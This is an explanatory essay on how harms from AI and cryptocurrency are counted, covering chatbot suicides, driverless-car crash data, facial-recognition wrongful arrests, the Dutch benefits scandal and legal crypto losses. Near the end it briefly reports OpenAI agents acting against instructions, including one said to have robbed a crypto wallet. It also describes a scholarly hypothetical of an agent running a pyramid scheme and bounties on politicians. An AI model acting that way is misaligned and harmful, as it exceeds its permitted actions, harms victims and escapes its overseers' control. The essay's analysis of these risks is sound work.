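According to the World Health Organization, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If a billion people use chatbots and die by suicide at that rate, about 90,000 of them will do so each year, or more than 1,700 a week, even if chatbots have no effect. Many of their devices will contain recent chatbot conversations, and some of those conversations will be about despair, because people talk to chatbots about whatever is on their minds.

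The true number could be higher or lower, since chatbot users differ from the world population in age, country and health. Better figures for these wouldn't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. A 1% change in the rate among users would mean 900 more or 900 fewer deaths each year, and a journalist could collect dozens of heartbreaking cases either way. The people saved wouldn't appear on any list, and most of them wouldn't know they had been saved.

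A 1% rise would mean 90,900 deaths, including 900 that would not have happened without chatbots. If nothing distinguished the cases, the chance that a chatbot made the difference in any one death would be about 1%, and a civil court usually requires more than 50%. Every family could therefore lose in court even though chatbots had caused 900 deaths. Transcripts help because the cases do differ, and an extreme transcript may persuade a jury about a single death, but the total can't be worked out from transcripts.

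National death statistics would probably not reveal it either. Random variation in a total of 90,000 is only about 300 deaths a year, so a change of 900 would stand out if nothing else affected the total, but other factors also change it. In the US, suicides rose by nearly 5% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### A study that could

The best test would compare randomly assigned groups. Giving half the users a chatbot that developers believed to be dangerous would be unethical, but a company could randomly divide its users between two safety designs that experts consider equally defensible. For example, one design might end a conversation about suicide and hand the user over to a crisis line, while the other might continue the conversation and keep urging the user to get help. Researchers would then match accounts to official death records, under strict privacy rules.

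The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for a one-year study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference. The last column assumes that researchers include only users who have shown signs of suicidal planning, and that these users' suicide rate is 50 times the average, a figure made up for illustration.

| Difference in suicide rate | Deaths expected per group | Users per group, average risk | Users per group, 50 times average risk |
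|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 157,000 | 1.7 billion | 35 million |
| 10% | 1,570 | 17 million | 350,000 |
| 20% | 390 | 4.4 million | 87,000 |

Nobody could detect a 1% difference in death rates among ordinary users, because the study would need nearly half the people on Earth. Detecting a 10% difference among high-risk users looks feasible for a company that has about a million such users every week. The hard parts are matching accounts to deaths in many countries and persuading companies to run a study that could be used against them in court.

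Such a trial would compare two chatbot designs. To compare using a chatbot with not using one, researchers could study sudden changes in access, such as Character.AI's restriction on teenagers, and track distress or emergency visits as well as deaths, which are rarer. Coroners could also routinely record chatbot use and compare people who died with similar people who didn't. But distressed people may turn to chatbots more often, so the comparison could make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. Doctors face the same difficulty with antidepressants, which are common among people who die by suicide.

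### Evidence that chatbots help

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among users with symptoms of depression, those symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than in the waiting-list group.

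The trial is good evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can relieve distress, at least compared with no treatment. But the researchers monitored the conversations so they could step in if someone was in danger, which doesn't happen when a teenager uses a general-purpose chatbot. The trial, with 210 people over four weeks, was also too small and short to measure an effect on suicide.

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. Like the accounts of bereaved families, theirs are sincere and come from people who know the circumstances well, but can't show what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who counts the lawsuits as evidence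 that chatbots cause deaths should therefore also count these accounts as evidence that chatbots prevent them.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Chatbots may well help some users and harm others, so even if their net effect on deaths is near zero, they could be causing many deaths and preventing about as many.

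### Crashes and miles

Both of the figures missing for chatbots are available for cars. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The rule covers driverless cars like Waymo's, in which no one needs to watch the road, and driver-assistance systems like Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human driver remains responsible. Companies must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the outcome was serious enough.

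This deliberately loose test depends on whether the system was on, not on whether it caused the crash. A similar rule for chatbots would make companies report the death of anyone who had recently been talking to their chatbot. The loose test works for driverless cars because their mileage is known, so researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers.

Fortune reported in November that Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in the US, had found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. The comparison covered more than 270 million miles up to June 2026.

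Counting Waymo's crashes is fairly simple, but estimating how often comparable human drivers crash is harder. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, an earlier study from the company. They took police records of crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, excluded types of road that its cars didn't use, and gave more weight to the areas where the cars drove most. They also raised their estimate of the human crash rate because people don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that roughly 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

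### Objections to the comparison

Critics can fairly point out that Waymo chose the method and benefits from the result. For example, the correction for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate used for comparison. If the 82% includes the 32% correction, removing it would reduce the advantage to about 74%, so the correction can't account for most of the gap.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on Waymo's reports because they come from people seeking compensation. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, studied 25.3 million Waymo miles using data from the insurer Swiss Re. They found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Waymo staff took part in this study too. Both claims were still open, and a few more would noticeably change such a small count.

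Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers, and cars too old to have automatic emergency braking. A sober, careful person in a new car is safer than average, so Waymo's advantage over that person is smaller. Swiss Re researchers compared Waymo with recent car models driven by people and still found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo, but they couldn't isolate sober, careful drivers.

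The right standard depends on what the taxi replaces. A Waymo ride has a larger benefit than average if it keeps a man who has been drinking from driving home, but it may add risk for a commuter who would otherwise take a train, because trains are much safer than cars. Waymo's figure compares driving only with other driving, so it doesn't show whether the taxis reduce the number of people hurt in a city.

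There is much less evidence on deaths than on injuries. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had about three deaths over the roughly 270 million miles Waymo has driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers on this measure. Waymo has driven roughly that far, but its record includes a death. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles stopped at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died.

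That death belongs in a count of fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, even though the Waymo did nothing to cause it. Human drivers' totals include people who were hit while waiting at a light, so leaving that death out of Waymo's total would make the comparison unfair. But so few deaths are expected that one more or less changes the rate greatly. Waymo probably prevents deaths, since it has far fewer serious crashes, but the death count alone can't yet prove it.

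### Driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems have a longer record of deaths than chatbots, but their risk is harder to measure. Drivers turn the systems on mainly where driving is easy, especially on motorways, so crashes per mile make them look safer than they are. A fair comparison would need crashes per mile for similar cars on the same roads with the system off.

The number of crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot depends on how strict the test for a link is. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use before closing its investigation in April 2024. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a role. In many crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to react, and NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers attentive was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do.

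The reports are also incomplete because Tesla learned of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-recorded crashes. Deaths are more likely to be noticed than minor collisions, but investigators may still not know whether the system was on.

In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. The driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, admitted he was at fault, and Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

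## Harm without a crime: automated decisions and legal crypto losses

AI and cryptocurrency also hurt people without fraud or misuse. For example, police jail someone because facial recognition software matched their face to a thief's, or a tax office demands that a family repay years of benefits because a computer model flagged them. A court may later rule that the officials broke the law, but the software was used for its ordinary purpose and no criminal took the money, so fraud totals don't include these cases. Similarly, someone can buy crypto tokens legally on an honest exchange and lose their savings when the price falls.

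### How a score becomes a decision

Facial recognition software turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers and searches a database for the photos with the most similar numbers. The suspect may not be among the results, and if the suspect's photo isn't in the database, every match is wrong. If a database holds photos of 10 million people and one stranger in a million looks enough like the suspect to count as a match, a search will return about ten innocent people.

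Risk-scoring models can go wrong because of their training records. Say two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 benefit claimants, and 5% of the claims in each contain mistakes. If inspectors check everyone in the first neighbourhood but only 100 people in the second, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. A model that treats unchecked claims as correct will rate the first neighbourhood ten times as risky as the second.

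A person still has to make the arrest or stop the payment. That person often has a heavy caseload and sees the score but not the reasons for it. Accepting the score is quicker than overriding it, which takes work and may need explaining later. The person affected usually hears only the decision and may never learn that a model was involved.

### Jailed in a state she had never visited

In June 2021 Kimberlee Williams accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards at the gate checked her identification, found warrants from Maryland, where she had never been, and detained her. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has taken up her case, describe how police came to suspect her.

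Someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security camera image to an email list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name and photo. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties also investigated Williams, after learning only that Williams was already a suspect in the first.

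Detectives compared the photos, thought the two women looked alike, and applied for warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams spent six months in jail and lost her job before Maryland dropped the last of the charges.

The software's contribution is much clearer here than in the chatbot cases, because nothing else connected a woman in Oklahoma to bank fraud in Maryland. But the detectives could have prevented the arrest by checking where she was when the fraud took place, since her social media posts showed she was in Oklahoma.

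Police often try to confirm a facial recognition match by showing it to a witness alongside photos of other people. The witness's choice is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software picked the suspect out of a huge database for looking like the culprit, and an honest witness is likely to choose the same face. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that involved such line-ups.

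Police and lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police accused of trying to lure a child, describe his arrest differently. Police reported a 93% match, according to News4JAX (2026), but that figure normally measures how similar two photos are, not the probability that they show the same man. Police also point out that two witnesses picked Dillon from a set of photos, as Biometric Update reports. His lawyers reply that the false match had already tainted the photos. They also allege that officers omitted licence-plate records and McDonald's ordering records that pointed away from him from their warrant request, according to Hoodline (2026).

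### At least 16 arrests

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested between 2019 and 2025 after relying on false matches. By June 2026 the ACLU was citing at least 15. The list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, wrongly identified as a check fraud suspect in 2024, and "Nick", a father whose arrest Payne (2026) investigated in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Adding them to the 14 gives at least 16 documented cases.

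Other published counts differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, although Biometric Update had already reported ten the previous summer. News4JAX attributes "more than two dozen" to Dillon's attorneys. This may be a mistake for "more than a dozen", since the ACLU represents him and was citing 15 that month.

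The cases have come to light slowly and partly by luck. The ACLU added Williams's arrest to its list nearly five years after it happened. In Orlando, the use of facial recognition on Beau Burgess emerged only in a later internal investigation, according to Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice group. The match that led to Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno came from a casino's system (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*), so a log of police searches might not have shown it. A judge had ordered officials to expunge Nick's case, but they left a police report in place. Without it, a journalist might have found no record of the case.

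Nobody knows the true number of these arrests, mainly because police often don't have to disclose that they used the software. The AI Incident Database groups many of them in a single entry, based on a *Washington Post* investigation, and notes that some of the people arrested never knew about the match. The known cases are probably also the easiest to disprove. Several of the 14 people lived far from the crime, and one was eight months pregnant, while the suspect was not. An innocent man who lives two streets from a robbery and was home alone that night has no such proof. If he pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, the match will appear to have been correct.

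Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches, and there is no national count. The 16 cases do not show how many guilty people the software helped to find, or how many innocent people witnesses would have picked out without it. They do suggest that the errors fall unevenly. Nine of the ten people in the earlier count were Black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies that found higher false match rates for people of color, women, and the youngest and oldest adults.

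Many police departments tell officers to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead. Florence and Orlando both had such a policy, but it did not prevent the arrests of Osorio and Burgess. After a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, one of three people its police had wrongfully arrested, Detroit barred officers from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a photo line-up. Searches there have fallen 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

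Courts may push other departments the same way. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's suit against the detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective denies wrongdoing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

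The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that scored claims for the risk of mistakes, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Lacking Dutch nationality raised a claimant's score. Amnesty International studied the system in 2021 and found that the officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly.

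Much of the harm after that came from the rules, which required parents to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a family received €10,000 and couldn't prove that it had paid €200 of its own share, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back. Officials assumed that families who made minor paperwork errors were committing fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019. Some parents fell deep into debt or divorced, and others lost custody of their children. The Government of the Netherlands' *Additional support for affected parents with children taken into care* (2022) describes the team that the government set up in 2022 to support parents who had lost custody.

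One way to divide the blame is to imagine changing one part of the system at a time. If officials had kept the model but reclaimed only the unproven amount, the family in the example would have owed €200. If they had kept the rule but chosen claims at random, each family they caught would have owed as much as under the model, though fewer of those families would have been immigrants. The rules and the officials therefore explain most of the severity of the harm. The model only partly explains which families were harmed, because investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

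The parliamentary inquiry's 2024 report spread the blame even more widely, criticising government policy, officials who treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and the MPs and journalists who had stirred up alarm about fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

The number of victims is still in dispute. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the tax office wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds under its anti-fraud policy. The estimate covers the whole policy and doesn't count the model's errors separately. The government at first expected several thousand victims, but 68,376 people had come forward by January 2024, and 44,000 eventually received compensation.

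Insiders told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of those 44,000 were not victims. The NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that the government had recognised these parents because it believed the tax office had stopped their benefits without a warning letter, but records show that many did get letters. The finance ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

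If the insiders are right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were real victims, which is close to the earlier estimate. But parents who were sent a letter, and so had a chance to respond, could still have faced an unjust decision. Each parent received at least €30,000, so the disputed payments come to at least €600 million. Most counts of harm in this field are too low because victims stay hidden, but this one may be too high because the government chose to accept the word of people it had previously disbelieved.

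### How many crypto buyers lost money?

The most cited estimate of legal crypto losses comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. In *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices*, Auer, Cornelli and colleagues (2022) simulated what users of crypto exchange apps would have gained or lost. They used downloads of more than 200 apps in 95 countries between August 2015 and June 2022, because they had no records of what people bought or sold.

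In the first simulation, everyone bought bitcoin on the day they downloaded an app. By October 2022, 73% of users would have been losing money, because they had bought at more than $20,000, which was above the price that month. In the second, everyone bought $100 of bitcoin in the month they downloaded the app and every month afterwards. This time 81% would have lost money, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 they put in.

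These are reasonable guesses, but real buyers could have done better or worse. Some people downloaded an app and never bought anything. Some sold near the top, while others bought obscure tokens that fell much further than bitcoin. Someone who used three exchanges may count as three users.

The date matters even more than these assumptions. Bitcoin later climbed to $126,000, then fell to about $80,600 in 2025, according to Việt Nam News' *Bitcoin in flux, leaving investors in losses*. dpa-AFX's *Bitcoin-Crash geht weiter* (2026) reported that it was approaching $40,000 on December 5, 2026. The table shows what $1,000 would have been worth to three imaginary buyers who never sold.

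| Price paid for bitcoin | Value at $20,000 (autumn 2022) | Value at $126,000 (2025 peak) | Value at $40,000 (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,600 | $4,000 |
| $30,000 | $667 | $4,200 | $1,333 |
| $60,000 | $333 | $2,100 | $667 |

Nobody in the BIS data could have paid more than $69,000, the highest price until then, so no one in the first simulation would have had a loss at the 2025 peak. The 73% was a fair estimate for late 2022, but it is a mistake to quote it as a permanent fact about crypto.

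Totals for legal losses need similar care. *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day* (Belov, 2026) reports that Bitcoin holders realised $5 billion of losses in one day in December 2026 and $9 billion over two days. The two-day total is more than the $7.2 billion in crypto investment fraud that victims reported to the FBI for all of 2025. A realised loss is the difference between a coin's price when it last moved and its lower price when it moves again. The total leaves out everyone who sold at a profit, and it can include coins that owners moved between their own wallets.

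Falls in market value are an even worse guide. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues report in *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (2023) that over $1.8 trillion of crypto value disappeared in the 2022 crash. Suppose ten people each buy a token for $10, and then one more token sells for $100. The ten tokens are now worth $1,000 on paper. If the price drops back to $10, their market value falls by $900, but they are still worth what the ten people paid.

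Losses that seem legal at first can also turn out to involve a crime. More than $450 billion of that value vanished around the collapse of TerraUSD, a stablecoin, in May 2022. As with FTX, people first put the losses down to a bad investment, in this case a failed design, but TerraUSD's creator, Do Kwon, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025.

### "They knew the risks"

Defenders of crypto reply that adults may risk their own money. People also lose their savings on restaurants and racehorses, and few people call those losses a social harm. They add that when a buyer pays $60,000 for a bitcoin that later falls to $20,000, the seller still has the $60,000.

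The second half of this reply is weaker than the first, because a thief also gains what the victim loses, and nobody subtracts the thief's gain from the cost of theft. The trade differs from theft in that the buyer agreed to it, so the defence depends almost entirely on consent. It also matters who gains. Nearly a million investors in Donald Trump's memecoin, a token with little behind it but his name, lost a total of $3.8 billion, according to *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Trump disclosed $636 million in earnings.

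Cornelli and colleagues found a similar pattern in bitcoin. After the collapse of TerraUSD and again after that of FTX, addresses with more than 1,000 bitcoin reduced their holdings while those with less than one bitcoin added to theirs. They conclude that large investors probably cashed out at the expense of small ones. But some of the shift may have come from frightened customers moving their coins off exchanges, which keep many customers' coins at a few huge addresses. Those withdrawals would have produced the same pattern without any sales.

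It is harder to judge how well buyers understood the risk. Auer and colleagues found that new users tended to arrive about two months after the price rose, and that nearly 40% were men under 35. They worry that many were poorly informed. But in *Are Cryptos Different?*, Kogan, Makarov and colleagues (2023) compared how the same kinds of people trade crypto and stocks, and found that neither inattention nor a taste for lottery-like bets explained why they traded the two differently. They suggest that buyers took a rising price as a sign that more people would adopt crypto, which would push the price higher still. Buyers who reasoned this way may have been wrong, but they still chose to buy.

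### Who agreed to what

Kimberlee Williams made no comparable choice. She did not ask to have her face compared with a thief's, and reading a warning could not have helped her avoid it. The Dutch parents did apply for a benefit and could expect the tax office to check their claims, but they did not agree to have their nationality counted against them. They could opt out only by giving up childcare help they might have needed in order to work.

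A crypto buyer can also limit the loss in advance, since someone who puts $500 into bitcoin without borrowing can lose no more than $500. Williams had no way to limit her time in jail, and she got nothing in return for the risk, whereas the buyer had a chance of profit.

But crypto also harms some people who never chose it. In Brookings' *Understanding and regulating crypto harms* (2025), Tonantzin Carmona points out that some state pensions and workplace retirement plans now hold crypto, and that bitcoin mining, which uses a great deal of electricity, has been linked to higher energy bills in some communities. A retired teacher whose pension fund buys bitcoin may know as little about the purchase as Williams knew about the search in Maryland. Carmona also argues that teaching people about crypto is no substitute for regulation, since the law protects bank customers without expecting them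 to be experts in banking.

Some people choose their exposure to AI, such as a passenger who orders a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the taxi has made no such choice. A crypto buyer's consent may reduce what the seller owes them, but it doesn't make the loss smaller. A man who lost his rent money on a memecoin may face eviction, just like one who lost it to a scammer.

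## Arguments that the two records are alike, and that they differ

Molly White spent years documenting crypto's frauds and failures before writing about AI at length. In April 2024, she concluded in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* that her feelings about the two technologies were "actually pretty similar". If she is right, crypto's record shows much of what to expect from AI.

### Does AI repeat crypto?

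White found that AI and blockchains both do badly at much of what people try with them, can't do what their makers promise, and are good at some things that may not be worth doing. Blockchains, for example, suit making irreversible payments and gambling on token prices. She also judged that AI's costs were "similarly monstrous" and that its benefits didn't justify them.

White used AI for proofreading, found it more helpful for coding, and thought it more broadly useful than blockchains. But she compared it to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern, and wrote that a coding assistant was "not going to architect a project for you".

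That description is out of date. On his blog, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose AI experiments White had cited, quotes Paul Dix on a million-line program that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months. The program now runs on millions of developers' machines. Dix concedes that the AI had an advantage, because it was translating existing software into another language and could compare its results with the original, but no intern could have done it even with that advantage.

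Willison also quotes a more sceptical programmer, Daniel Stenberg of the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data. AI agents converted curl's 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 lines in another language, Rust. In the roughly three weeks this took, the real project fixed more than 200 bugs. The AI versions have none of those fixes, and Stenberg doubts they will keep up. This is a good reason not to replace curl with a copy, but a much smaller complaint than White's in 2024, that her coding assistant kept suggesting code that didn't work at all.

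A critic can reach White's conclusion without the premise about usefulness. Aredridel (2026), in *The AI hater's guide to code with LLMs (The Overview)*, calls AI coding tools "genuinely useful" but still considers language models a net negative for humanity. A critic who takes this position has to show that the harm outweighs a substantial benefit, which is harder than showing that it outweighs a trivial one.

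White's list of AI's harms includes electricity and water use, underpaid workers who label disturbing material, lost jobs, deepfakes, sexual abuse and biased policing. Few of these have a counterpart in crypto's fraud totals, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Calling the two "similarly monstrous" is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement. White criticises both because of a belief that technology should serve human needs rather than mere profits, according to EFF, a digital rights group, but two technologies can fail to do that in very different ways.

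Better AI models could increase both the benefits and the harms. The fluency that helps a programmer write to a foreign client also helps a scam worker write to a foreign victim. Evidence of only the benefits or only the harms does not show which is growing faster.

Treating AI as a single technology is also a problem. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has written books about both bitcoin and AI, told an interviewer that anyone who offers one way to think about all types of AI is oversimplifying (VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI snake oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*). Using AI to write code, as with the million-line program, is different from using it to score Dutch benefit claims, so the record of one use is not a reason to accept or reject the other.

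White's more recent comparison concerns political spending and doesn't depend on AI being useless. In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* (2026), she explained that she had expanded her record of crypto's political spending to include AI. She had found more than $400 million in contributions from the two industries and their executives in the 2026 election cycle. Josh Vlasto, a longtime adviser to the main crypto campaign group, also runs a pro-AI one, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funds both. Gerard makes the same point about shared funders in *Molly White interview* (2026).

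White now describes AI's risks as "different but similarly serious", and traces the risks of both industries to companies that take the profits while the public bears the harm. This argument is stronger than the one from 2024, because a company can sell something useful and still leave other people to bear the damage. Shared donors are evidence of shared political interests, but two industries can both want weaker rules for products that do quite different kinds of harm.

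AI companies also don't all want the same rules. In one New York congressional primary, a group backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz spent $6.3 million against a candidate who favoured regulating technology, while a group backed by Anthropic spent about $3.5 million to support him. White sees this mostly as a fight between competitors.

### Are they only tools?

Defenders of both technologies argue that people commit the crimes and the technology is only a tool. The FBI describes AI this way. Whitehurst and Malekan (2023) make the same argument about crypto in detail in *Politicians and regulators keep shouting that crypto is synonymous with fraud*. Whitehurst is head of regulatory affairs at the company Lukka, and Malekan teaches at Columbia Business School.

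Defenders of cryptocurrency argue that most of the value held in crypto, and almost all the value moved with it, has always been legitimate. They point out that no deception has ever come from the Bitcoin network itself. In their view, FTX was a financial firm's fraud rather than a crypto fraud, and blaming crypto for it makes as little sense as blaming the stock market for Bernie Madoff's huge investment fraud.

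The point about FTX is partly right, but crypto did more than provide the setting, because FTX's own token helped make its sister firm look rich. The word "always" is also doubtful. Foley and colleagues attributed 23% of the dollar value of bitcoin transactions up to 2017 to illegal users, which fits "most" but not "almost all".

Tracing companies' estimates for recent years, at around 1% or less, fit the claim better. But a small share of value doesn't mean the harm is small, because legitimate trades don't make up for victims' losses. Suppose 1,000 traders move $1 million each through crypto in a year, and scammers take $50,000 from each of 100 retired people. The scams account for $5 million of $1.005 billion, or 0.5% of the value, but the victims are 9% of the people.

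Whitehurst and Malekan compare crypto fraud to the occasional plane crash that makes headlines, and bank fraud to the car crashes that kill far more people. But they don't give the losses per customer, or per dollar moved, for crypto and banks, which they would need to support this comparison. Banks could have more victims simply because they have many more customers.

The illicit share is more useful for deciding what to do about the harm. If 99% of crypto activity is lawful, a ban would mostly stop lawful activity. Someone could defend chatbots the same way, because nearly all conversations are harmless. But if a chatbot with a billion users seriously harmed one in a million of them each week, it would harm 1,000 people a week.

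The tool defence is better as an argument about blame. A scammer who uses a false face on a video call is responsible for the lie, whoever made the software. But makers still choose what their tools can do and how easily. X restricted Grok's photo editing after users had spent weeks using it to undress strangers in pictures, and it could have done so before releasing the feature.

The defence is much weaker when nobody misuses the system. The parent asked a chatbot an ordinary question about a schoolteacher, and the chatbot invented the theft conviction, so there is no criminal to blame instead of the company. The Munich court treated the false summaries in its case as Google's own statements.

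Calling a chatbot a tool doesn't clear the company that made it. The company can reply that all tools sometimes fail and that users should check what the chatbot tells them. But if a ladder breaks under someone who is using it properly, people ask whether the manufacturer made it badly. They can ask the same about a chatbot, or about a crypto lending program that loses its customers' savings because of a bug.

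### What can missing records show?

The records capture a smaller share of AI's harms than of crypto's, because victims nearly always know when they have paid in crypto but can easily miss AI's part in a harm. Crypto's documented losses run to billions of dollars and far exceed AI's, but this difference doesn't show that AI does less harm.

Others might make the opposite mistake of arguing that AI's harm must be vast because nobody has measured it, which assumes that whatever nobody has measured is large.

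A reasonable defence of the first argument is that if AI were doing enormous damage, surely someone would have noticed by now. Whether that is true depends on how well people have looked. Suppose an investigator thinks a harm is equally likely to be vast or small, then searches for clear evidence of it and finds none. How far this should lower the investigator's estimate that the harm is vast depends on how likely the search was to find such evidence if it were.

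| Quality of the search | Chance of finding evidence if the harm is vast | Chance if it is small | Probability that the harm is vast, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Poor | 5% | 1% | 49% |

Finding little evidence of harm makes a vast harm unlikely only if the search was thorough. Driverless car companies in the US have to report serious crashes, so a lack of reports would be good evidence of safety. But nobody systematically checks what chatbots tell people about their neighbours, so the small number of defamation lawsuits is poor evidence that false accusations are rare.

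AI's recorded harms probably fall short of the true total, because victims feel ashamed, don't know what happened, or settle in private. But these reasons don't show how large the gap is, so they don't establish that the unmeasured harm is vast, as some people believe. If undercounting were enough to prove that, it would also prove that AI's unmeasured benefits are vast, since nobody counts the people whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor.

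OpenAI publishes a list of cases in which its models acted against instructions or safety rules. The list had 19 entries by mid-October 2026, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). OpenAI says the industry still lacks clear standards for disclosing such cases (CTech, *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*). If a company publishes no list, its models may behave better than OpenAI's, or it may be less open. But OpenAI's 19 cases don't prove that hundreds more are hidden.

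Random checks would give a better answer than either argument. If a company ran its models a million times, checked 2,000 of those runs at random and found four incidents, it could estimate a total of about 2,000. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 5,000. That range is wide, but it would rule out a total as low as a handful or as high as a hundred thousand, provided the checkers could recognise incidents.

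### Do they differ in kind?

Another argument is that the two records can't be alike because crypto moves value, while AI produces content and takes actions. According to the University of Bern's CRYPTO group (2026), Ari Juels, a computer scientist who studies both, calls AI a "soft" technology because no one fully understands its models or can fully trust them. A crypto program, by contrast, follows its code exactly, even if the code contains a mistake.

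This difference helps explain why people can measure most crypto harms in dollars but have to measure many AI harms in other ways. But the difference is between the technologies, and a single harm can involve both. The hardest case for the argument is an AI agent with a crypto wallet. An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks using other software, so one with a wallet can both decide on a payment and make it.

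Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that such access creates dangers that access to a bank account would not. They imagine that someone tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings, and the agent decides to launch a pyramid scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. It runs the scheme through a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold tokens and send them automatically when conditions are met.

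Marino and Juels give names to three things that crypto adds. The table applies each to the pyramid scheme.

| What crypto adds | Effect on the scheme | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No bank can halt the contract, which may go on taking money after someone shuts the agent down | Exchanges can refuse to turn the proceeds into ordinary money |
| Anonymity | Investigators may not know who wrote the contract, or whether a person or an agent did | The ledger is public, and many exchanges identify their customers |
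| Automaticity | The agent can hire strangers through a contract that guarantees payment, so they needn't trust it | The contract needs a reliable way to tell that they have done the work |

The last of these could make the scheme much more dangerous. In the imagined case, the agent bets some of its profits that politicians will die and then offers a bounty for killing them.

Marino and Juels sometimes overstate how little control anyone has over blockchain accounts. They write that these accounts can never be frozen, but also note that the issuers of major stablecoins can freeze their coins. This is a large exception, since stablecoins made up most illicit cryptocurrency volume in 2024. Among other limits, they acknowledge that Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. Their argument is strongest for an AI agent that uses tokens without an issuer and never needs to exchange them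 for dollars.

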